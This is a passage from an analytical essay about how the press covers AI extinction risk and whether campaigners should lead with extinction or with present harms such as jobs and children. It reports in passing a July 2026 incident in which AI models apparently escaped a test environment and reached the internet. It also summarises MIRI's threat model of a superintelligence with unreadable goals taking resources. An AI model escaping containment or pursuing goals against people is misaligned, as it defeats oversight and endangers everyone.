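| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China, India and the Middle East | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American newspapers were more than twice as likely as the other newspapers to be negative about AI. However, they were less negative about AI than about other subjects.

Piper and Pearman next asked whether this general negativity explains the cautionary morals. North American AI stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry one, but the gap fell to 5.0 points when the researchers adjusted for whether stories were negative or positive. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points whichever newspaper they left out. So about two thirds of the original gap goes along with the darker tone of North American news, and tone does not account for the rest.

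This evidence that American journalists have no special concern about AI is weaker than it looks. A story that warns about AI will usually be negative because of the warning, so adjusting for tone removes some of what the researchers wanted to measure. The comparison stories avoid that problem, but the question in the published instructions to the models is how a story represents AI. That makes little sense for a story about an airline, and Piper and Pearman do not say whether they changed the question for these stories.

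The keywords are also imprecise. Two people rated samples of them and found 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant, but the two models' rankings of the most common keywords agreed only slightly to moderately. The cautionary keywords include "trust", which a journalist may use when urging readers to trust a new scanner, but leave out "greed", which is typical of North American coverage and central to many campaigns against AI companies.

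The researchers also sorted the North American stories by industry. Coverage of AI in politics, media, entertainment and law was the most negative, while stories about AI in healthcare were generally more positive. The healthcare coverage is consistent with the polls, in which people had high hopes for AI in medicine.

All of these findings describe news from before September 2024, so they predate the Raine family's lawsuit, most of the opposition to data centers and the break-in at Hugging Face. Piper and Pearman expect regional habits of reporting to persist, and perhaps they have, but newspapers that generally favor bad news have since had far more of it to report about AI.

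### Which risks the news reports

Tone is only part of framing, because two equally gloomy stories can be about different harms, such as unemployment and extinction. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied which harms journalists report. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to identify 16,312 that reported a negative effect of AI and to sort the effects into categories.

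About half of these articles (50.6%) reported what the researchers call societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, and about a third (32.9%) reported legal risks or violations of rights. Existential risks appeared in 7.24%, or about 1,180 articles, which is fewer than 3% of all those collected. Environmental risks appeared in 1.86%. News about AI's harms in the two years after ChatGPT appeared was overwhelmingly about present harms. Environmental concerns have become much more prominent since then, and data centers are now a subject of local protest across the United States.

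These percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o was not very good at the sorting. Researchers judge this kind of task by recall, the share of true cases that the model finds, and precision, the share of its finds that are correct. They often combine the two in a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average F1 score across all the categories was 0.60, where 1 is perfect, so Allaham and colleagues reported only the six categories with a recall of at least 0.70. Some of those had a precision in the low to middle 0.60s. If 100 effects truly belong in a category with a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.63, the model will find 70 of them and wrongly add about 41 others, for a total of 111. The total is nearly right even though many of the individual classifications are wrong, so the ranking of the categories is more believable than the exact figures.

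The same team's six-country study, mentioned in the first section, used different categories, which GPT-4o handled much better (F1 of 0.90). In that study, Allaham and colleagues found that socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles on AI's harms, 37.3% of American ones and 25.1% of Israeli ones. Misuse by malicious people such as hackers and propagandists got the most attention in Australia (38.6%) and the least in the United States (31.1%).

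The study compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The table shows how many articles from outlets at each end of the scale reported each kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
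| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-wing outlets gave more space to discrimination than left-wing ones did, and the victims in their stories were often conservatives, whose opinions chatbots allegedly treated unfairly. Left-wing stories covered an algorithm that refused mortgages to applicants of colour, or police who wrongly arrested a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. Both audiences may agree with a campaigner that AI is biased but disagree about whom it harms.

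Right-wing outlets were covering the risk of human extinction from AI well before September 2026. Their coverage of AI safety failures concentrated on loss of control and the end of humanity, while left-wing outlets focused more on chatbots with weak safeguards. In the 27-country study, 9.1% of articles from right-wing outlets mentioned existential risks, compared with 6.8% from left-wing ones. The American right-wing sample is small, at roughly 460 articles, and neither study could collect paywalled articles. Even so, the findings give little support to the idea that extinction is a subject for liberal newspapers.

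### Whom reporters quote

Journalists who cover AI have long relied on a small circle of sources, many of them in the industry. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study of British news, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that nearly 60% of the articles they examined were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources worked in industry, almost twice as many as worked in universities.

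Later research by Brennen and colleagues, which Ryazanov and colleagues summarise, looked at the experts who appeared in American and British news over 30 years. The ten most cited AI researchers took up 70% of the space, and only 6% of the experts were women. Experts from industry had an advantage over academics. The reporters are a small group too. One journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in a collection from four outlets over 11 years.

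Reporting that relies on company sources can still produce coverage that companies dislike. A reporter who quotes only industry insiders will depend on press releases when there is little news, but will also give a great deal of attention to an insider who resigns in protest. University researchers who give the same warning for years may get much less attention.

### September 2026: Coxon, Hubinger and the press

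On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

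Stanciuc (2026) set out the rest of Coxon's argument for the technology site The Next Web in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not dismiss it as fake. He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also said that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

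The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems reliably do what people intend (alignment), replied that Coxon was right. He wrote that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

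Hubinger's reply was at least as newsworthy as the resignation, because a former employee may have a grudge, but Hubinger was still in charge of the work he was describing. Stanciuc made this point but slightly overstated Hubinger's claim, reporting that Anthropic was not on a path to finding a plan. Hubinger had said "not clearly", leaving open the possibility that it was.

Stanciuc described the situation as a trap in which everybody believes in the danger but nobody can stop alone. In Entman's terms, the cause of the problem is competition, so the implied remedy is a rule that binds every company. If the story had blamed greed, readers might have concluded that the executives deserved punishment.

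Other outlets emphasized different aspects of AI risk. A *Wall Street Journal* story, linked in Heer's *A.I. Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out of Control* (2026), covered fears of "out of control" AI. TechSpot put both extinction and the race between companies in its headline, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). Shammas's CNN article, *Parents confront a new fear* (2026), began with a mother who read the warnings on her phone after taking her children to school and stopped dead in the street. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar calls this approach an episodic frame, one that presents an issue through a particular person or incident. A thematic frame would instead place the warnings in a wider context, such as the state of AI regulation.

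The newsletter writer Hopkins (2026) reports in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that Coxon's post had 104 million views by the following day. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read it will be much lower. The view count also can't be compared with the tenfold rise in 2022 and 2023, which is based on what journalists published.

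Journalists soon began discussing the coverage itself. On the Media, a public radio programme about the press, examined it on 19 September in the episode *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026). Three days later, Linehan (2026) complained in an *Irish Times* column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, that media coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers".

Some critics thought reporters had given Coxon too much authority. Ball (2026) argued in *The New World* article *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. Ball went further in the *Prospect* article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, and called extinction a story that the industry itself has imposed.

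The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) made a more useful distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He accepted that someone with about three years at the two companies could testify to what people there think, but complained that journalists too rarely separate this from the question of whether those people are right. Coxon's post was good evidence that researchers at AI companies fear extinction, but much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is.

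Reporters and critics also had trouble with the dates. In an interview with *WIRED*, Coxon discussed his warning that people who develop AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Davila Montenegro (2026) argued in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that the word "could" matters and tends to disappear when people repeat such a warning. Predicting that dangerous AI will exist by 2030 is a much smaller claim than predicting that, by the same year, somebody will also deploy it, the safeguards will fail and everyone will die.

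Marcus's own headline shows how easily this happens. It denies that AI "is going to" kill everyone by 2030, but by Marcus's account, Coxon told the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity *might* not be here in five years. Hubinger's estimate covered the period up to 2036, and a chance only a little above 10% would still make survival far more likely than extinction.

The harshest critic was the technology journalist Karl Bode, who accused the press in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) of telling the public that software had become conscious and was about to kill everybody. Bode wrote that *The New York Times* had presented Coxon's resignation as a brave rebellion that would change everything, although Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and offered no evidence. Bode also argued that reporters ignored corruption, pollution and the damage AI does to workers.

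Part of this criticism is mistaken. The four months don't include Coxon's longer spell at OpenAI, and neither his post nor Hubinger's reply mentions consciousness. A program doesn't need to be conscious to do damage, as the break-in at Hugging Face had shown in July. Bode's criticism of the evidence is stronger. Coxon's post reported what insiders believed, and a reporter could have spent more of the story asking what those beliefs were based on.

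Coxon's politics drew suspicion from both sides. Marcus said that people apparently on the right had tried to portray Coxon as a Democratic operative. Two weeks later, after Coxon had praised President Trump's deal-making on Fox News, Bode asked whether he had voted for Trump.

### Does coverage change opinion?

McCombs and Shaw's caution about their Chapel Hill figures applies to AI too, since journalists may follow their readers' worries, or both may react to the same events. Allaham and colleagues cite older surveys about other new technologies that suggest coverage influences opinion. But when a survey finds different opinions among people who follow the news closely, it is hard to tell whether the news changed their opinions or they chose it because of opinions they already held.

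The best evidence that news has an effect of its own comes from an experiment on topics other than AI risk. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish articles on agreed topics in randomly chosen weeks. In 2017 they reported that Twitter posts on the subject increased over the following week by about 63% of a normal day's volume. Because the timing was random, neither public opinion nor outside events could explain the increase. So journalists can make people talk about an issue, which is closer to agenda-setting than to changing anyone's mind.

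For AI, the timing fits more than one explanation. Americans' concern jumped in 2023, just as coverage multiplied and became more alarming. But ChatGPT had arrived in the same period, and millions of people had tried it and drawn their own conclusions. Pew's figure has hardly moved since then, even as the amount of coverage has varied. If alarming coverage steadily produced alarm, we would expect the figure to have risen.

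Comparing countries doesn't settle whether coverage shapes opinion either. India's newspapers are more positive about AI than North America's, and a smaller share of Indians are mainly concerned about it. Positive coverage may make Indians more hopeful, or editors may print hopeful stories because readers expect to gain from the technology.

Party loyalty may shape people's views of AI more than the number of alarming articles they see. In the articles from 2022 to 2024, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-wing ones, yet in 2026 Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to be very concerned about AI. The comparison is imperfect because the outlets' readers are not the same people as the parties' voters, and concern about AI covers much more than extinction.

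To isolate the effect of September's coverage, a pollster would need to survey the same people before and after 8 September and record which stories each had seen. Even then, people who sought out the news about Coxon might already have been growing more worried because of July's break-ins. Randomised message tests avoid this problem because participants don't choose what they see, but reading one message in a survey is very different from seeing three weeks of headlines.

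## Whether to lead with extinction or with present harms

Campaigners have had to choose their words without knowing how much news coverage changes public opinion. Many of them fear that AI could kill everyone or permanently escape human control. Some of these campaigners think a campaign should say so at once and ask for a halt. Others would begin with jobs and children, because listeners already worry about those.

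### The case for saying it plainly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, worked for many years on the technical problem of making advanced AI safe before turning mainly to policy and persuasion. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, made its case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that developers grow a model by training it and cannot choose or even read the goals it ends up with. A superintelligence whose goals differed from ours could pursue them by taking the energy and materials that people need to live. They say there would be no second attempt, because the first failure would kill everyone.

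MIRI (2024) wants to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most capable AI systems worldwide, and it plans its public statements around getting that into law. It argues that legislators work by compromise, so a bill that starts as a mild response to a vaguely described danger will end up milder still. They will refuse to bargain away the important parts only if they understand that the alternative is the death of everyone, "including their children", so MIRI concludes that somebody has to tell them this.

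MIRI also argues that hardly anyone is making the candid case, because many organisations already take the diplomatic approach, even though some of their staff privately agree with MIRI. It adds that audiences are tired of political performance and can tell when someone is manipulating them. MIRI accepts that officials may discount what it says or stop inviting it to meetings, but expects a reputation for straight talk to be worth more in the end.

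Even MIRI has a smaller request for the meantime, which is that governments and companies build an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt dangerous development if they later decide to. It also says in a footnote that never building smarter-than-human AI would be a tragedy, and that people should build it once they know how to do it safely. A listener who hopes AI will cure cancer can accept MIRI's warning without giving up that hope, though the cure might take longer.

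Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI company Conjecture, and a colleague who signs as Gabe argue in their 2023 essay "Lying is cowardice, not strategy" that honesty is a moral duty as well as a tactic. They describe meeting many people who privately thought that work towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly supported weaker measures because a stop seemed infeasible. Some endorsed "responsible scaling policies", under which a company keeps building more capable models and promises to add safeguards as it goes. Leahy and Gabe argue that anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever their intentions.

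Leahy and Gabe argue that each person's silence makes it harder for the next person to speak. Suppose a minister consults ten specialists, eight of whom think development should stop, but only one says so. The minister will reasonably treat a stop as a fringe idea, and the other seven will have one more reason to keep quiet. Leahy and Gabe think the Overton window, the range of positions that people can safely hold in public, stays narrow partly because the people who could widen it are waiting for someone else to do so. Voters can hardly demand a halt either if no one has proposed one.

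### How well plain speaking has worked

Soares gives some evidence in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), published before the book. MIRI asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse the book. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares also recalls a dinner where the other guests were trying to persuade an elected official, but felt able to mention only modest dangers, such as AI helping Iran to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

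Soares acknowledges that the evidence is selective. Famous strangers seldom replied, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. No member of Congress who praised the book in private had yet done so in public. Praising a book is also a much smaller commitment than voting for a worldwide shutdown.

ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, asked lawmakers to put their names to a statement that mentioned extinction. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes the group's meetings with members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies between late 2024 and May 2025. People had told ControlAI that no lawmaker would sign such a statement, but one in three of those it met did.

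The briefings began with the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023, a less abrupt opening than "everyone will die". Lawmakers read which Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies had signed it before hearing why these people were worried. If García Martínez had started by saying that AI might cause extinction, lawmakers would have asked how, and García Martínez would have had to prove it as a stranger from a campaign group.

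A success rate of one in three is impressive, but it applies only to lawmakers who had agreed to a meeting. ControlAI did not give a softer briefing to a comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have signed after hearing only about jobs. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* also asks for much less than MIRI does. It mentions the risk of extinction, praises specialised AI for science and medicine, and asks the UK to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but it does not commit signatories to a halt.

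ControlAI has since asked for more, drafting a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the UK parliament, although Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. PauseAI, a volunteer movement, also wants a halt. As an intermediate step, it marched in London in February to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause, which it hoped would lead to binding international rules (PauseAI, 2026).

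The dispute over California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to learn from such cases. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, according to Soares. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. After the veto, one drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He thought politicians took it for an attempt to protect large companies from competition, and that people who expect everyone to die would look "fishy" asking for annual reports. He concedes that the veto fits both explanations. The drafter was surprised by the endorsements of the book, but argued that the success of a bold approach in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023.

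Soares's reasoning implies that ControlAI's first statement should have looked fishy too, because it combined a warning of extinction with a request for regulation. A third of the lawmakers signed it anyway. Perhaps they cared more about being able to defend the remedy to colleagues than about whether it matched the danger.

### Asking for a ban with extinction last on the list

A campaign can also make a drastic demand without putting extinction first. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably.

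The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* begins with the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring. It then lists people's fears, including economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and dignity, and national security risks, and ends with "even potential human extinction". This gave people with very different concerns a reason to sign. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. By the summer of 2026, the institute counted 134,015 signatures.

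Several signatories addressed the public's mixed feelings. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who wanted powerful tools developed rapidly to cure diseases but no autonomous machines smarter than people. That position fits the views of the many Americans who expect AI to help medical research but not the country.

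The statement's breadth leaves open what would count as a scientific consensus or strong public support, and who would decide whether either existed. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Other signatories may have had a real ban in mind, and the signatories would have to settle that difference before anyone could write a law.

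In the autumn of 2026, Team Human, a group of popular video creators, went further in mixing the two kinds of warning. Its *#TeamHuman* petition says AI is developing faster than people can control it and asks for a global slowdown through international agreements. On the same page, the group complains about fake content, scams, the copying of artists' work and the algorithms that shape children.

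### The case for starting with jobs and children

The best-developed argument for leading with present harms comes from the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that studies how to engage the public on AI risk, and two partner organisations. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) take the risk of extinction seriously, but observe that three years of prominent warnings about it had produced no mass movement. They blame three features of human psychology.

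People avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, often by dismissing whatever reminded them. Trippenbach and colleagues expect a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to attract attention and then trigger this defence.

People also underestimate exponential growth. Suppose the longest task an AI system can complete takes a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. After a year, it is four hours. Someone who expects it to keep growing by three hours a year will predict 16 hours after five years, but by then it will have doubled ten times, to 1,024 hours. A forecast of superintelligence within a few years sounds like science fiction to such a person.

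People remember information better and engage with it more when they can relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. An AI takeover is hard to relate to because nobody has lived through one, while every parent can imagine losing a child. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout these years, while searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the news reported Adam Raine's suicide and his parents' lawsuit.

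In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, and 69% of parents worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. Seismic also tested messages on Americans, and extinction came last of six themes.

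### AI as part of a wider grievance

Trippenbach and colleagues offer a broader explanation for these answers. People with less money are more suspicious of both AI and institutions than better-off people, who tend to be more optimistic about AI. The researchers suggest that better-off people see AI as part of a system that works for them, while others see it as another thing making life "more pressured and less stable". A focus group respondent from Illinois said that the rich people behind AI "just see dollar signs". A campaign could therefore gain support by connecting AI with complaints people already have about work, money and powerful companies.

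The American surveys described earlier fit this idea, since upper-income people were twice as likely as lower-income people to expect AI to be good for them personally. But lower-income people may simply be right that they are less likely to gain. Trippenbach and colleagues draw their figures about trust from one survey and their figures about AI largely from another, so they can't show that the same people hold both grievances.

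The two groups that the team considers easiest to mobilise also don't fit the explanation well. The "World Guardians" are fairly affluent and don't feel that their jobs are at much risk, but they worry about future generations and the wider world. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are highly educated and use AI enthusiastically, although they do fear for their jobs. The World Guardians also count against the self-reference argument, because they are moved largely by what happens to other people.

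Trippenbach and colleagues then set out how complaints about present harms could lead to protection from catastrophe. Campaigns about jobs and children make AI more important to voters. Groups with different complaints all press for action, which the team calls "policy demand". Despite industry lobbying, legislators respond with broad measures such as safety testing and independent audits, which the government can later apply to catastrophic risks. The team compares this with how worries about dirty air, vanishing species and energy supplies became a single issue, "the environment", but warns that AI may not follow the same course.

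Such a chain fails if any of its four steps fails. If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding once the one before it had, the whole chain would have about a 41% chance. The plain speakers need fewer steps, but one of those steps is persuading many busy legislators that everybody might die.

Organisers have reached a similar view from experience. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (spring 2026) quotes Alex McCoy, who recruits left-wing supporters for the campaign group Humans First. McCoy calls job loss, surveillance and data centers "symptoms" of a disease, which he says is billionaires concentrating power without guardrails. He thinks people worried about extinction are fighting the same disease. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit about extinction risk, says campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination".

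### Does the psychology carry over to AI?

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the three psychological obstacles from research on other topics and have no experiment showing that they apply to AI. Their evidence on death includes research on conversations about cancer care and on advertising. People may react differently to an extinction warning, because the death it describes is uncertain and shared with everyone else, while a cancer patient faces one that is personal and immediate.

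The evidence for terror management theory is also weaker than the paper suggests. In a classic experiment, Americans who had written about their own deaths showed a stronger preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. A group of laboratories repeated this experiment in a project called Many Labs 4 and reported in 2022 that they could not reproduce the result. One failed replication doesn't refute a theory supported by hundreds of studies, but a campaign shouldn't depend on the theory.

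Even if the theory is right, it doesn't clearly favour messages about children. Adam Raine's story is about a death, yet Trippenbach and colleagues themselves say the public couldn't look away from it. They could reply that it was someone else's death, but they also think the story affected parents because parents imagined losing their own child. According to the theory, reminders of death also make people cling to their existing beliefs, so someone who already distrusts AI companies might cling to that distrust.

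Exponential growth seems a smaller obstacle for campaigners than it was in 2025, when they had to ask the public to imagine what future models might do. Since July 2026, they have been able to point to something that has already happened, the break-in at Hugging Face.

A warning about extinction can also be personal. MIRI's strategy document mentions legislators' own children, and the mother in CNN's story stopped in the street just after dropping hers off at school. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which dramatised a nuclear war and affected opinion. They argue that its audience knew about Hiroshima and that many people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is a reasonable answer, but it implies that an abstract danger can become personal once people have seen a small version of it.

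Research on health campaigns suggests another possible reason why extinction warnings fail. Kim Witte and Mike Allen found in a 2000 review that frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also convinced people that they could do something effective about the threat. Otherwise, strong fear tended to make people defensive. A smoker can quit, but it is much less obvious what most people can do about superintelligence. Sherman told Transformer that the task is to persuade people "that they can make a difference". If the same is true of AI, this would matter at least as much as the choice between jobs and extinction.

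Warnings of extinction may lead a few people to violence. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk from AI, on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Transformer suggests that such violence may be a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a movement that could turn people's fear into political action. PauseAI, whose online forum the suspect had used, condemned the attack. Climate campaigners have spoken of existential danger for decades without setting off a wave of attacks on oil executives, so the message alone is probably not the cause. Campaigners still have reason to offer frightened people lawful ways to act.

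### Would laws against present harms reduce the larger danger?

Trippenbach and colleagues name several measures that public anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to. The table adds parental controls and limits on data centers. The effects in the last column are inferred from what each measure would require, and nobody has measured them.

| Measure | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
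|---|---|
| Parental controls and age limits | Almost none |
| Safety tests before public release | Useful, but would miss models that a company uses only internally |
| Independent audits | Useful if auditors can inspect unreleased models and the systems that contain them |
| Liability for harm | Encourages care over smaller accidents, but nobody could sue after an extinction |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Helps governments learn about dangers inside companies |
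| Limits on data centers | Slows the growth of computing power, unless companies build elsewhere |

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so a law that only made companies test models before selling them would have required roughly what OpenAI was already doing. An auditor with authority to inspect the test environment might have found its security flaw.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a broad popular movement would drop extinction from its demands. He told Transformer that demands that draw a crowd, such as a moratorium on data centers, aren't necessarily good policy. He also worries that a badly run movement could waste experts' credibility and the public's general support for regulation. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the people who turn up in organised groups will shape the result.

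Trippenbach and colleagues share part of Leicht's worry. They warn that parental controls and similar steps could satisfy the public without giving a government any new ability to supervise AI companies. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raine lawsuit, but these would not have stopped its models from reaching the internet in July.

Opposition to data centers has interfered with the industry's plans more directly. According to Lichtenberg, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Few of them needed to believe that AI could cause extinction. If more computing power leads to more dangerous models, people who were angry about electricity bills may have delayed that danger slightly, although some of the projects will move elsewhere rather than be cancelled.

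A coalition can also write both kinds of concern into one agreement before anyone drops either. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the Seismic Foundation, ControlAI, PauseAI, the American Federation of Teachers and the Institute for Family Studies. But a declaration doesn't oblige its endorsers to defend one another's clauses when a legislature starts cutting provisions, which is when MIRI expects the important parts to be lost.

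### Is it honest to start with jobs?

Someone who fears extinction but campaigns about jobs might be lying by Leahy and Gabe's definition. The most popular reply to their essay objected that most people would call this misleading at worst. It gave the example of a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and who is dishonest only if they conceal that they would prefer $20. A participant in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* who had moved to Washington said that people who don't state their full beliefs do make it harder for others to be honest. But she thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words, and had become more sympathetic to those who work with government.

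The comparison justifies making a modest demand better than it justifies giving a reason other than your real one. The campaigner for $15 still wants higher wages because workers need the money. Suppose an organiser tells warehouse staff that she is fighting for their jobs, but privately thinks that jobs hardly matter because everyone will soon be dead. Every sentence she says may be true, yet the staff would be wrong about why she is there. If she worries about both and mentions jobs first, she has only chosen which concern to raise first. One way to tell the difference is to ask her whether jobs are her main concern and see whether she answers truthfully. Sherman passes that test, having told Transformer outright that the main concern is extinction.

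Trippenbach and colleagues openly tell their readers that they want to use present harms as a route to controls on catastrophic risks. Their advice about vivid stories is harder to defend. They explain that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so Raine's death may lead the public to think such deaths are more common than they are. They then recommend vivid stories of this kind "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who follows that advice should at least tell people how rare the cases are, if that is known.

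Blunt warnings can also mislead if they claim more than the speaker believes. In their model press release, Leahy and Gabe write of "more than a 10% chance" that everyone will die. Someone who believes that figure would be exaggerating if they repeated "everyone dies", even if saying so felt courageous. Yudkowsky and Soares can say it honestly because they are close to certain.

The idea that honesty earns the public's trust is still mostly a guess, but concealment is risky because anyone can look up what an organisation's founders have written. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, said in a survey of AI safety experts that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust the movement's stated motives. If a campaign about children turned out to have another motive, industry lobbyists could use that against it.

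### Did September 2026 prove the plain speakers right?

Jacob Coxon's resignation post seems to refute a footnote by Trippenbach and colleagues suggesting that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction. Ten months after the footnote, extinction dominated the news, and even Senator Cruz, who had earlier warned against regulations that would put the United States behind China, was alarmed.

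However, similar warnings had reached far fewer people. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post, which passed 100 million views within days, with Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" reached about 1 million in two days. If the messages were much the same, something else made most of the difference. Coxon had Evan Hubinger's public support and wrote after what Hajdari (2026) calls "a summer of AI containment failures". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also notes that Americans had long been souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers. Coxon's extinction warning may therefore have succeeded partly because people were already angry about present harms.

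Some politicians were addressing AI's dangers before Coxon wrote anything. In April, members of a congressional subcommittee discussed their fears of destruction alongside chatbots' access to government data and AI-generated pornography, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office. Common Dreams reports that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence the week before the resignation. Much more followed the resignation, including a former UK Treasury minister's call for an international treaty on superintelligence and world leaders' calls at the United Nations to slow the race towards it. Writing for the Future of Life Institute in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' words but asked for practical solutions.

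Coxon may have had few members of the public left to convince. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. That result is hard to reconcile with what Trippenbach and colleagues wrote a month later, that the public considers catastrophe unlikely, though "somewhat likely" covers a wide range of views. Such widespread belief had not produced a mass movement. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), which reports the poll, describes a hypothetical reader who sees the September warnings and asks a chatbot to draft an email within the hour.

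Trippenbach and colleagues' main claim was about sustained mobilisation, which a burst of attention doesn't refute. When pollsters asked people in October which single issue mattered most to their vote, hardly anyone named AI. Two days after Coxon's post, Forlini (2026) complained that it left people anxious without telling them what to do. Witte and Allen found this combination of strong fear and no remedy very unhelpful in health campaigns.

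Fear of extinction is enough to motivate a small number of people. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* (2026) describes Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put her degree on hold because she thinks AI could end humanity within two years. She volunteers for PauseAI and helped to organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned. Sherman, who now favours indirect approaches, joined the cause after reading an article in which Yudkowsky predicted that everyone on Earth would die. Extinction warnings recruit people like these, who will work for years, but a campaign that needs millions of votes also has to reach people who will give it very little time.

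## The view that extinction warnings serve the companies

Campaigners who argue over whether to mention extinction first or last mostly agree that the danger is real. Other critics also want governments to restrain AI companies, but think that talk of extinction helps those companies. Their suspicion grew on 12 September 2026, when the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

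Two days later, Lennard (2026) asked in the Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* why three multibillionaires would agree that their own products might be too dangerous. Lennard argued that, whatever their beliefs or motives, talk of existential risk gives them a convenient way to avoid dealing with the harm AI already does. They also spoke just as people of all political views were uniting against data centers and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

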